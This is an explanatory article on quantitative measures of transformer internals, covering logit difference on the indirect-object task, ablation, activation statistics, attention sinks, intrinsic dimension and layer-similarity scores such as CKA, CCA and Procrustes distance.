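# Quantitative measures of the internal structure of transformer models

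## What it means to measure the inside of a transformer

A transformer is a type of neural network that takes in a sequence of text and predicts what comes next. Nearly all current language models are transformers. Anyone with a copy of one can inspect its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and record every intermediate number it computes while making a prediction. Few of those numbers mean much on their own. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks produce their outputs, therefore summarize them by measuring, for example, how similar two layers are, how well a simple classifier can recover a word's grammatical role from a layer, or how much a prediction changes when one part of the network is disabled. Each measure requires researchers to do different things to the network and supports different conclusions.

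### One forward pass

A forward pass is a single run from input text to prediction. For example, GPT-2 small might be given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which most readers would complete with "Mary". OpenAI released GPT-2 small in 2019. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads.

The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each one. It adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and at any depth it equals the original embedding plus everything that earlier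 layers have added. Writing h for the stream, and leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give one layer as two additions:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention moves information between positions. Each head multiplies the stream at every position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value vector. To update one position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with its own key and the key of every earlier position. It divides the results by the square root of the number of entries in a key vector and applies a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to one. These weights form the attention pattern. The head averages the value vectors using the weights, multiplies the average by a fourth matrix, called the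 output matrix, and adds the result to the stream. If a head at the final "to" puts most of its weight on "Mary", the vector it adds at "to" depends mainly on the stream at "Mary". The queries and keys determine which positions a head draws on, while the value and output matrices determine what it copies from them, so researchers can measure the two separately.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer vector, typically four times as long, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the stream's length. The entries of the long vector are the MLP's neurons.

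After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the residual stream at the final position into one score for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and a softmax turns them into probabilities.

An activation is any number or vector that the network computes internally for a given input. Most measures need activations from many inputs. A researcher runs n inputs, records the same d numbers for each, and stacks them into an n × d activation matrix X, with one row per input and one column per neuron or coordinate. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), uses this layout. For example, recording a 768-dimensional residual stream after layer 6 at the final token of 500 prompts gives a 500 × 768 matrix.

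### The indirect-object task

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, turned sentences like the one about Mary and John into a standard test case called indirect object identification. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The correct answer is the indirect object (Mary) and the chosen wrong answer is the subject (John). Their main score was the logit difference:

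logit difference = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

A softmax makes each token's probability proportional to e raised to its logit, so e raised to the logit difference equals the probability of "Mary" divided by the probability of "John". A difference of 3 makes "Mary" about 20 times as likely as "John", since e³ ≈ 20. A difference of zero means the two are equally likely, and a negative difference means "John" is more likely.

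Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Its mean logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to typical odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name. The right name's average probability was only 49%, with the rest spread over all other tokens, including the wrong name. The logit difference compares only the two names, so it measures the model's preference between them separately from whether it predicts a name at all.

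Many measures compare a normal run with an altered one. Ablation replaces a component's activation so that it no longer carries its usual information. A component here is any part that can be studied alone, such as a head, an MLP layer or a neuron. A counterfactual input is a second prompt that supplies replacement activations and matches the first prompt but has a different correct answer. One example is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", where the answer is now "John". Wang and colleagues used a variant with three unrelated names, so no name is the right answer.

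### What a score depends on

A measure is a function of four things:

score = m(model, part examined, inputs, settings)

The figure of 3.56 is specific to GPT-2 small, the logits at the final token, sentences from the 15 templates, and the convention of subtracting the subject's logit and taking the mean. Wang and colleagues also tested the same network after inserting a sentence that mentioned the indirect object again, such as "Mary had a good day". The mean logit difference fell to 1.23, against 3.55 on the ordinary sentences in the same comparison, and the model scored the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the mean difference was 3.64.

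*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a helpful distinction from statistics between the estimand, which is the quantity a researcher wants, and the estimator, which is the procedure that approximates it. For the logit difference, the estimand is the average over every sentence the templates could produce, and the estimator is the average over the sentences the researcher actually ran.

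The gap matters more for the importance of a single component. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, start from a score for one component e on one pair of prompts, x and its counterfactual x′. With the logit difference as the output, it reads:

S(e, x, x′) = logit difference on x with e set to its value on x′ − logit difference on x

A negative S means that the component was supporting the right answer. The target is the average of S over all prompt pairs in the population, and the estimate is the average over the pairs in a dataset. Computing S exactly for every connection in the network takes two forward passes per connection per input, so researchers often approximate it with gradients (the rates at which the output changes as activations change). A reported score can therefore differ from the target because the dataset is small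 or the approximation is poor. Changing how the counterfactual prompts are built changes the target itself, so two groups that build them differently can get different scores for the same attention head without either having made a mistake.

### Invariance, repeatability and validity

Some changes to a representation should not affect a score. An invariance of a measure is a change, such as a rotation, that leaves its value the same. Rotating the activation vector (3, 4) to (5, 0) changes its first coordinate from 3 to 5 but keeps its length at 5, so length is invariant to rotation. The logit difference is invariant to adding the same number to every logit. Adding 10, for example, raises the logit of "Mary" by 10 but changes neither the difference nor any probability.

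Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream together with all the matrices that touch it would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so the architecture makes no single coordinate of the stream special. MLP neurons are different because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, so a rotation would change the computation. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that individual coordinates of the stream do stand out in trained models. It tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales weight updates dimension by dimension. A measure that reads single coordinates may therefore pick up a by-product of the training algorithm, but any measure unaffected by rotation will miss that those coordinates stand out.

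Klabunde and colleagues list six groups of transformations that researchers treat as harmless, from reordering the neurons to any invertible linear map followed by a shift. They argue that a measure should be invariant to exactly the transformations that the researcher believes leave representations equivalent. A measure with too few invariances distinguishes representations that the researcher considers equivalent, while one with too many equates representations that are distinct.

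A measurement is repeatable if rerunning it gives the same answer. Rerunning a fixed network on the same prompts is a weak test, because the arithmetic barely varies. A more informative test changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the sample of prompts or the random seed. Méloux and colleagues resampled each original dataset 100 times, with replacement, and repeated the whole analysis on each new dataset. They distinguish this sampling variance from sensitivity to method, such as switching from means to medians. Even exact scores for a single connection varied greatly from prompt to prompt, so an average reported without its spread omits much of the result.

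Validity is harder to establish. A measure is valid if it tracks the property it is named after, and even a perfectly repeatable score may not. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper runs a similar test on BERT, an early transformer from Google, with random weights. A simple classifier could still predict the sentiment of film reviews from the activations with better than trivial accuracy. Random weights still give different words different vectors, and the words of a review carry its sentiment. The accuracy was therefore not evidence that the network computes sentiment. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and checking whether the trained one does better.

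A measure can also be checked on cases where the answer is already known. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, scored how far various directions in the activations of a chat model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, lay within a subspace associated with moral content. At the token just before the model's reply, directions known to be moral scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile for random directions, 0.557. A low score for any other direction at that position would have looked like evidence that the direction was not moral, but it would have been uninformative. The example comes from a single research programme, but the hazard is general, because a measurement of this sort still returns a plausible number when it fails.

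The choice of inputs can also make it unclear what a component should be named. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model and a set of sentences in which every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. A neuron that responds to all of them could be detecting doctors or males, and no score computed on those sentences can show which. The indirect-object templates have the same weakness. John is both the subject and the only name that occurs twice, so a head that responds to John might be detecting the subject or the repetition. Sentences with an extra mention of Mary separate the two, and the model's errors on them suggest that it relies heavily on repetition.

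### Families of measures and the claims they support

The table below groups the main measures by what they require. In the table, a probe is a small model trained to predict a labelled property from activations. A sparse autoencoder is a model trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. A circuit is a subset of components and connections said to carry out a behaviour.

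| Family | What it needs | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics of activations, attention and weights | Recorded activations or weights | Description |
| Similarity of two layers or models | Activations of both on the same inputs | Description |
| Probes | Recorded activations and labels | Decodability: the information can be read out |
| Vocabulary readouts | Recorded activations and the unembedding weights | Decodability, in terms of next tokens |
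| Sparse autoencoder scores | Many recorded activations; labels or interventions for some scores | Description or decodability; causal effect only with interventions |
| Effects of single components | Interventions, often with counterfactual inputs | Causal effect on the tested inputs |
| Attribution scores | Gradients, often with counterfactual inputs | An estimate of causal effect, to be checked by intervention |
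| Circuit scores | Interventions on many components at once | Causal effect of the set, under the chosen ablation |
| Match with a proposed algorithm | Interventions and the algorithm's predictions | Causal effect of the kind the algorithm predicts |
| Measures followed through training | Saved copies of the model, plus whatever the repeated measure needs | The same claim as the repeated measure, over time |

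The last column reflects a ladder of evidence that Joshi and colleagues take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual, and evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next. Their example is a chat model refusing a request. If a probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations, then refusal is decodable there, but the layer may play no part in producing it. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, then the activations have a causal effect on refusal for the prompts tested. This doesn't show that they are the only mechanism, or that the effect would hold for a new kind of prompt. A counterfactual claim is about what the model would have done with a particular prompt under a change that nobody made.

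Researchers have no agreed way to judge whether an interpretation is complete or whether it contains anything superfluous. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a review of open problems in statistics, counts this among the field's gaps. Definitions of "complete" also differ. Barez and colleagues define completeness as the share of a behaviour that the identified components account for. Wang and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a circuit and the full model should keep performing alike whichever of the circuit's parts one removes from both. Their circuit for the indirect-object task reproduces most of the model's logit difference but fails the hardest version of that test. Maleki and colleagues suggest that statisticians could define a "variance explained" for circuits, by analogy with R² in regression. That figure would still depend on how one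 switches off the rest of the model, which researchers do in several ways.

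## Statistics of activations, attention and weights

The simplest measures are summary statistics, which a researcher computes from recorded activations and attention patterns or from the weights alone.

### Size and sparsity of activations

The norm of an activation vector x with d entries is its length:

‖x‖ = √(x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²)

Two vectors can have the same norm even if one spreads its length over every coordinate and the other has all of it in one. Kurtosis tells them apart. Writing x̄ for the average entry, it is:

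kurtosis(x) = average of (x_i − x̄)⁴ ÷ [average of (x_i − x̄)²]²

Entries drawn from a bell curve give a kurtosis of about 3, while a vector of 4,096 entries with a single non-zero one gives about 4,094. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, use a related score based on the shares p_i = x_i²/‖x‖²:

R(x) = ln d + Σ p_i ln p_i

R is 0 when every coordinate has the same magnitude and ln d when only one is non-zero. Kurtosis and R both depend on the basis. Rotating (2, 0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, −1, −1) leaves the norm at 2 but lowers the kurtosis from 2.33 to 1 and R from 1.39 to 0.

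In trained language models, a few activations are far larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median in the same layer's output. In one layer of Meta's LLaMA2-7B, the four largest values were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, against a median of 0.2. The model's massive activations occur in only two coordinates, at the first token and at the first period or line break. Outlier dimensions, by contrast, are coordinates that are moderately large at many tokens. Using a common rule (magnitude above 6 at more than 25% of layers and 6% of tokens, in more than 90 of 100 sequences), the paper found ten outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B, and neither of the two massive coordinates was among them.

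They then overwrote the massive activations in the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the model run as usual. Setting four values to zero raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) from 5.47 to infinity and cut its average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69% to 37%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm. Setting the massive activations to their averages over 100 sequences also did no harm, and perplexity stayed at 5.47. These values must be large for the model to work, but they act like constants because their variation from one text to another carries almost no information. Ranking activations by size would therefore put the ones that reveal least about the input at the top.

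Sparsity is the share of activations close to zero:

sparsity = number of entries with |x_i| < ε ÷ number of entries

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Neural Activation Patterns Across Language Model Architectures*, set the threshold ε to 0.01 and took each model's highest sparsity over all layers. It ranged from 0.04 in BLOOM-560M and BERT-Base to 0.62 in StableLM-3B. They interpret high sparsity as efficiency, but with a fixed threshold, sparsity also depends on the scale of the activations. A model whose activations are all ten times smaller will look sparser even if it computes the same thing. Nonlinear functions that output exact zeros avoid this problem, because researchers can count the zeros without choosing a threshold.

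### Attention entropy and attention sinks

Attention entropy describes how widely one position spreads its attention. If A_ij is the weight that position i puts on position j, then:

H_i = −Σ_j A_ij ln A_ij

The entropy of a head's attention weights runs from 0, when all the weight is on one token, to ln n, when the weight is spread evenly over n tokens. Suppose a head at the eighth token of a prompt puts 0.9 of its attention on the first token and divides the rest evenly among the other seven, including its own. Its entropy is 0.52 nats (units based on the natural logarithm), which suggests a sharply focused head. If a researcher leaves out the first token and rescales the other weights to add up to one, each becomes 1/7 and the entropy rises to ln 7 = 1.95 nats, the maximum for seven tokens, which makes the same head look completely unfocused.

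Many attention heads put most of their attention on the first token, whatever that token is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. They usually count sinks by averaging the weight that each head gives the first token over all positions, then reporting the share of heads whose average exceeds a threshold. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) uses a threshold of 0.3, by which 85% to 100% of heads in the affected layers of LLaMA3 8B have a sink.

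*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), which proposed this metric, acknowledges that there is no principled way to choose the threshold and recommends fixing the length of the text, for example at 64 tokens. Length matters because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. A head that always spreads its attention evenly therefore gives the first token an average weight of 0.34 on an 8-token text, enough to count as a sink, but only 0.07 on a 64-token text. The choice of text also matters, since sinks persist on random tokens but disappear in Mistral and LLaMA models when the input is one token repeated.

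Length can distort entropy in the same way. Moghadasi and Ghaderi report that mathematical prompts produce the highest attention entropy in all six of their models, averaging 196 against 47 for scientific explanations, and attribute this to the complexity of mathematical reasoning. The ranking may largely reflect prompt length, because their formula adds up the entropies of all positions without dividing by the number of positions. For a head that spreads its attention evenly over the current token and all earlier ones, the formula gives 15 on a 10-token prompt and 42 on a 20-token prompt. Their mathematical prompts include a question about how far a train travels at 60 mph in 2.5 hours, while their scientific prompts include "Explain photosynthesis."

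### What causes sinks, and how changes of architecture remove them

A softmax forces each head's attention weights to add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to contribute must still attend to something. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that if a task requires a head to act only when a trigger token appears, any softmax model that does well on it must form a strong sink at the other positions. In a test with 1,000 examples, a one-layer softmax model put nearly all its attention on the first token at every non-trigger position. An otherwise identical model with ReLU attention, whose weights need not add up to one, did about as well without a sink.

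That explains why a sink is useful, but not why it forms on the first token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trace the following sequence in Llama and Qwen models:

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention layers apply the same fixed linear map to it in every prompt. This pushes its vector towards a particular direction.
2. An early MLP strongly amplifies that direction and produces massive activations. In seven models, over 98% of the vocabulary triggers them when placed first.
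3. Layer normalisation rescales the vector before the next attention layer. The few huge coordinates swamp the rest, so the result is nearly the same vector whatever the token was.
4. The token's key is therefore nearly constant, and many heads learn queries that match it.

Late layers then add values of similar size and opposite sign, which removes most of the massive activations before the unembedding.

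Researchers disagree about the second step. Sun, Canziani and colleagues assume that the MLP's nonlinear function barely alters its input at these tokens. Mao and colleagues found this approximately true in only one of six models, and instead traced the effect to a single coordinate of the MLP's input. In LLaMA-3.2-1B it is coordinate 894, which had a value of 8.8 at the first token of an example where every other coordinate was below 2. When they fed the MLP random vectors, moving the largest entry to coordinate 894 produced massive activations, but moving it to coordinate 0 or 1742 did not. The weights also support this explanation, since a large value in coordinate 894 drives almost exclusively one of the MLP's 8,192 neurons. Its R is 9.009 out of a possible 9.011, compared with an average of 2.9 over all input coordinates.

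Massive activations also appear more suddenly in some models than in others. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that they originate in a single layer of each model studied, and that attention sinks start in the next layer. But according to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), massive activations build up gradually over many layers in Phi-2 and OPT.

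Removing massive activations from a trained model can remove its sinks. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues deleted the first MLP's contribution to the first token in LLaMA3 8B, and the share of heads with a sink fell to zero in every layer. They mention exceptions in other models. Models trained without massive activations, however, form sinks anyway. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the recipe at a time:

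| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Bounded function of each coordinate instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate on each head, computed from the current activations | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Gate on each head, the same for every input | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
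| Training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |

A gate multiplies a head's output by a learned factor, so the output can be switched off without a sink. The table shows that sinks and massive activations can occur separately. Changing the normalisation nearly eliminates the massive activations but leaves the sinks, while training only on long contexts removes most sinks and makes the largest activation ten times larger. The LLaMA3 result probably arises because a trained model's heads depend on the massive activations it happened to learn, whereas a model trained without them learns to form sinks in another way. The size of the largest activation is also a poor guide to model quality, since it varies by a factor of 250 among models with perplexities between 9.8 and 10.4.

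Other designs change the softmax itself. One adds a learned number b to the denominator, so that some of the weight goes to no token at all. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is the same as a gate. If s_t is the raw attention score of token t and α_t its ordinary softmax weight, then:

e^{s_t} ÷ (Σ e^s + e^b) = α_t × σ(ln Σ e^s − b)

where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models have such a term, yet Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still found sinks on the first token in their middle layers. They suggest that the models continue to use that token to store constants, which the extra term cannot do. *Softpick* (2025) replaces the softmax with a function that can give every token a weight of exactly zero, and its 340-million-parameter model has no sinks.

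If a model already has sinks, weakening them may be better than removing them entirely. Shi and colleagues weakened the sinks in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B by masking some coordinates of the attention input. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 53.8% to 54.3%.

### How many directions the activations occupy

Anisotropy is the tendency of activation vectors to point the same way. A common measure is the mean cosine over all pairs of n vectors:

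anisotropy = average of (x_i · x_j) ÷ (‖x_i‖ ‖x_j‖) over all pairs i < j

An average cosine similarity near 0 means that the vectors point in unrelated directions on average, and a value near 1 means that they point in nearly the same direction. Subtracting the mean vector first can change the result greatly. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but after subtracting their mean, (10, 0), they become (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a cosine of −1. A shared offset like this can also inflate similarity scores between layers.

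Other measures count directions. They start from the covariance matrix of the activations, whose eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along its principal axes. Writing p_i for λ_i divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues, two common counts are:

participation ratio = (Σ λ_i)² ÷ Σ λ_i²

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

The participation ratio and the effective rank both equal k when k directions have equal variance and the others have none. Otherwise they can differ. Eigenvalues of 10, 1 and 1 give a participation ratio of 144/102 = 1.41 but an effective rank of 1.76, because the participation ratio squares the eigenvalues, which gives the largest more influence. Removing the dominant direction raises both measures to 2, even though the data then has one fewer direction.

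The same thing happens with massive activations. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues stacked the vectors of all tokens in a prompt into a matrix and computed the entropy of its squared singular values, which replace the eigenvalues when the mean is not subtracted. In several model families this entropy drops sharply in the middle layers, a pattern called a compression valley. They proved that one large vector is enough to cause it. If the first token's squared norm is c times that of all other tokens combined, the largest squared singular value is at least c/(c + 1) of the sum. With c = 99, that is 99%, however varied the other tokens are. The intervention that removed the sinks in LLaMA3 8B also removed the valley, leaving an entropy of 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of 0.02.

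The valley is therefore mostly due to the first token. If 100 tokens have mutually orthogonal vectors, and the first has a norm of 1,000 and the others a norm of 1, the same calculation gives an effective rank of about 1.00 for the whole prompt but 99 without the first token. It means little to report that middle layers "compress" the input without specifying which tokens went into the matrix.

### Intrinsic dimension across layers

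The participation ratio and effective rank count straight axes, so they overestimate the dimension of curved data. Points spread evenly around a circle have a participation ratio of 2, although one number, the angle, locates each point. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe the data locally. The TwoNN method estimates it from each point's distances to its nearest neighbour, r₁, and its second nearest, r₂. If the points are evenly spread at that scale on a surface of dimension D, the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ follows a known distribution, as *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) sets out:

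share of points with a ratio below μ: F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−D)

so −ln(1 − F(μ)) = D ln μ

Plotting the left side against ln μ gives a straight line with slope D. The median ratio is 2 when D = 1 but only 1.07 when D = 10, because in high dimensions a point's neighbours are all at similar distances.

The estimate depends on the size of the neighbourhood around each point. Noise adds dimensions at very small distances, and curvature distorts the estimate at large ones. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) uses 20 neighbours and takes the inverse of the average of ln(r₂₀/r_j) over all points and all j from 1 to 19. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, instead vary the number of neighbours and choose a range where the estimate is stable.

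They applied this to the last token of 20-token text samples in five models with 4,096-dimensional residual streams. The intrinsic dimension was in the tens at most. Its main peak began around layer 6 or 7 of 32 and was mostly over by layer 20, and a second, usually smaller peak followed near the end. In OPT, the main peak came later, between layers 17 and 23. Shuffling the words kept the dimension low in all layers, so the peak depends on coherent text. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) found peaks of 19 to 22, or 1% to 3% of the available dimensions, in six models with widths from 768 to 2,048.

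The rise and fall is fairly general, but the location and height of the peak vary. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) places the peak in the first third of protein models and reports that its height grows with model size, from 28 to 32 between two image models. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* places it in the middle-to-deep layers. *The representation landscape of few-shot learning and fine-tuning in large language models* (2024) reports that, in Llama and Mistral models answering multiple-choice questions, the number of worked examples in the prompt makes little difference in early layers but changes the profile from the middle layers onwards.

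These profiles are compatible with the compression valley, even though some of the same middle layers have both a high intrinsic dimension and a very low matrix entropy, because the two studies compared different sets of tokens. Cheng and colleagues compared the last tokens of thousands of texts, while Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared all the tokens of one text, including the first. The last tokens can vary across texts even if the first token in each text has huge activations.

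### Directions visible at the output

None of these counts distinguishes directions that affect the next token from those that don't. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, tried to separate them in eighteen models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Guda first removed the prediction direction, which is the unembedding vector of the token the model is about to predict, from the final-token activations. Guda then took the few directions along which the prompts differed most (D), followed by the next few (S). The remaining thousands of dimensions form the complement (F).

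On 224 prompts with one-token answers, the average participation ratio across the ten instruction-tuned models was about 4 for D and about 10.5 for S. The ratios had no clear relation to the width of the residual stream, which ranged from 2,880 to 8,192. On 96 open-ended story openings, the average for D was 13.6, so the participation ratio reflects the variety of the prompts at least as much as the model. Guda interprets the narrow region as an interface through which a much larger computation reaches the output.

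On the one-token prompts, the prediction direction was at an average angle of 84° to the main axes of variance, so a standard variance-based analysis can miss the direction that matters most for the next token. The angle is weaker evidence for Guda's proposal that training actively keeps the prediction direction separate from those axes, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are usually within two degrees of a right angle.

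The complement F was important despite its low variance. At a layer about an eighth of the way through the network, Guda scrambled the directions within F while roughly preserving its norm. This shifted the next-token probabilities by 2.8 nats of KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Halving the size of F shifted them by only 0.047 nats, about the same as randomising the four or so directions of D (0.052). F's effect is large partly because it has thousands of dimensions, and each direction in D matters more individually.

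### Statistics of the weights alone

Stable rank measures how many directions a weight matrix W acts on strongly. If σ₁ is its largest singular value, meaning the most it can stretch any vector of length one, then:

stable rank(W) = Σ σ_i² ÷ σ₁²

Squared singular values of 10, 1 and 1 give 12/10 = 1.2, which is lower than both counts above for the same values because this measure divides the sum by the largest value.

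Composition scores estimate from the weights whether a later attention head is built to read what an earlier one writes. Elhage and colleagues multiply each head's value and output matrices into one matrix, W_OV, and its query and key matrices into another, W_QK. Let A be the earlier head's W_OV and B one of the later head's matrices. The score, which *formalizing composition* examines in terms of singular values, is:

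C(A, B) = ‖BA‖ ÷ (‖B‖ ‖A‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Taking B to be the later head's W_QK gives K-composition, in which the earlier head's output affects the later head's keys. The transpose of W_QK gives Q-composition, which concerns the queries, and W_OV gives V-composition, which concerns the values.

A score of 0 means that the later head reads nothing the earlier one writes. High scores are harder to interpret because C can't exceed 1 divided by the square root of either matrix's stable rank. Each head in GPT-2 small works with 64 dimensions. If two heads used all 64 equally and the second read exactly what the first wrote, they would score 0.125. Randomly oriented heads would score about 1/√768 = 0.036, so a small score can reflect a strong connection. The scores also don't account for layer normalisation, any MLPs between the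 heads or the input text. An earlier head may be able to write to a direction that a later head reads, but rarely do so on real prompts.

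## Scores for the similarity of two layers or two models

Similarity scores compare two sets of activations recorded on the same n inputs, such as those from two layers of one model, or from the same layer in two models trained from different random seeds. Let X and Y be the two activation matrices, with the mean of each column subtracted. The matrices may differ in width, and the fifth column of X has no particular relation to the fifth column of Y, so subtracting one matrix from the other would not measure their similarity.

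### Four scores

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares relations between inputs instead of columns. The matrix XXᵀ is an n × n table of dot products between the vectors for every pair of inputs, and YYᵀ is the same table for the second representation. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables, treating each as one long list of numbers. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, show that this equals:

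CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² ÷ (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. The score runs from 0 to 1. It stays the same if one rotates either representation or multiplies all of it by a constant.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a direction in X and a direction in Y along which the inputs' values correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds the best pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The mean canonical correlation is the average of these correlations, and any invertible linear map leaves it unchanged, including one that stretches some directions and shrinks others. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a score with this property cannot distinguish between representations that have at least as many independent dimensions as there are inputs. Comparing 4,096-dimensional layers on 1,000 prompts would therefore be uninformative. Two variants are meant to make CCA more robust.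 SVCCA first drops the directions with the least variance, and projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of X.

The orthogonal Procrustes distance is the squared difference that remains after rotating X to fit Y as closely as possible:

d(X, Y) = min over rotations Q of ‖Y − XQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖_*

where ‖·‖_* is the sum of the singular values. Rotations, here including reflections, leave it unchanged. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, first scale each matrix to a norm of 1, which makes the distance run from 0 to 2 and removes the effect of overall scale.

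Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses only the identity of each input's neighbours. If N_X(i) and N_Y(i) are the k inputs closest to input i in each representation, then:

overlap = average over i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| ÷ k

The overlap stays the same as long as the neighbour lists do, even if the distances change. The Jaccard index is similar, but it divides the number of shared inputs by the number of distinct inputs across both lists. If two lists of ten share five inputs, the overlap is 5/10 = 0.5 and the Jaccard index is 5/15 ≈ 0.33.

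### A worked example

Suppose X and Y have two dimensions each. The first dimension is the same in both and has variance a. The second has variance b in both, but the two versions are uncorrelated with each other and with the first dimension. Only the shared dimension contributes to YᵀX, so:

CKA = a² ÷ (a² + b²)

The canonical correlations are 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.5, and the Procrustes distance after scaling is 2b ÷ (a + b).

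| Variances | Linear CKA | Mean canonical correlation | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| a = 10, b = 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| a = 1, b = 10 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.82 |

The two representations always share half their dimensions, and mean canonical correlation measures only that. CKA squares the variances, so one large shared dimension can hide complete disagreement in the other. If the inputs include first tokens, whose activations are far larger than the rest, CKA may mostly measure whether both layers have these massive activations. The Procrustes distance depends on the variances without squaring them, so its sensitivity to high-variance dimensions falls between that of the other two measures.

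Nearest-neighbour overlap has no such simple formula here, because it also depends on the number of inputs, n. As n grows, the ten nearest neighbours of any point get closer to it, so they must match it closely in both dimensions, only one of which is shared. The overlap therefore falls towards zero if the number of neighbours, k, is fixed. If k is a fixed share of n, such as 1%, the overlap approaches a constant.

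### Tests of the scores

Kornblith and colleagues tested similarity scores by training ten networks that differed only in their random seed. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another. With a good score, this should be the layer at the same depth. On a ten-layer image network, linear CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% to 15.1% for the CCA variants.

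This result did much to establish CKA, but it carries over poorly to transformers. In the same paper, every score passed the check on the 12 sublayers of a translation model's encoder. Depending on where in the sublayer the activations came from, accuracy ranged from 73.6% to 95.6% for linear CKA and from 87.8% to 95.3% for the mean squared canonical correlation, a CCA score. CCA was more accurate at three of the four places, perhaps because the test used 75,804 tokens, far more than the width of any layer. But CCA could not detect the effect of a step in the encoder that rescales each coordinate separately, because it is invariant to such rescaling. Its scores were identical before and after the step, whereas CKA scores after the step showed that attention sublayers resembled one another more than they resembled MLP sublayers.

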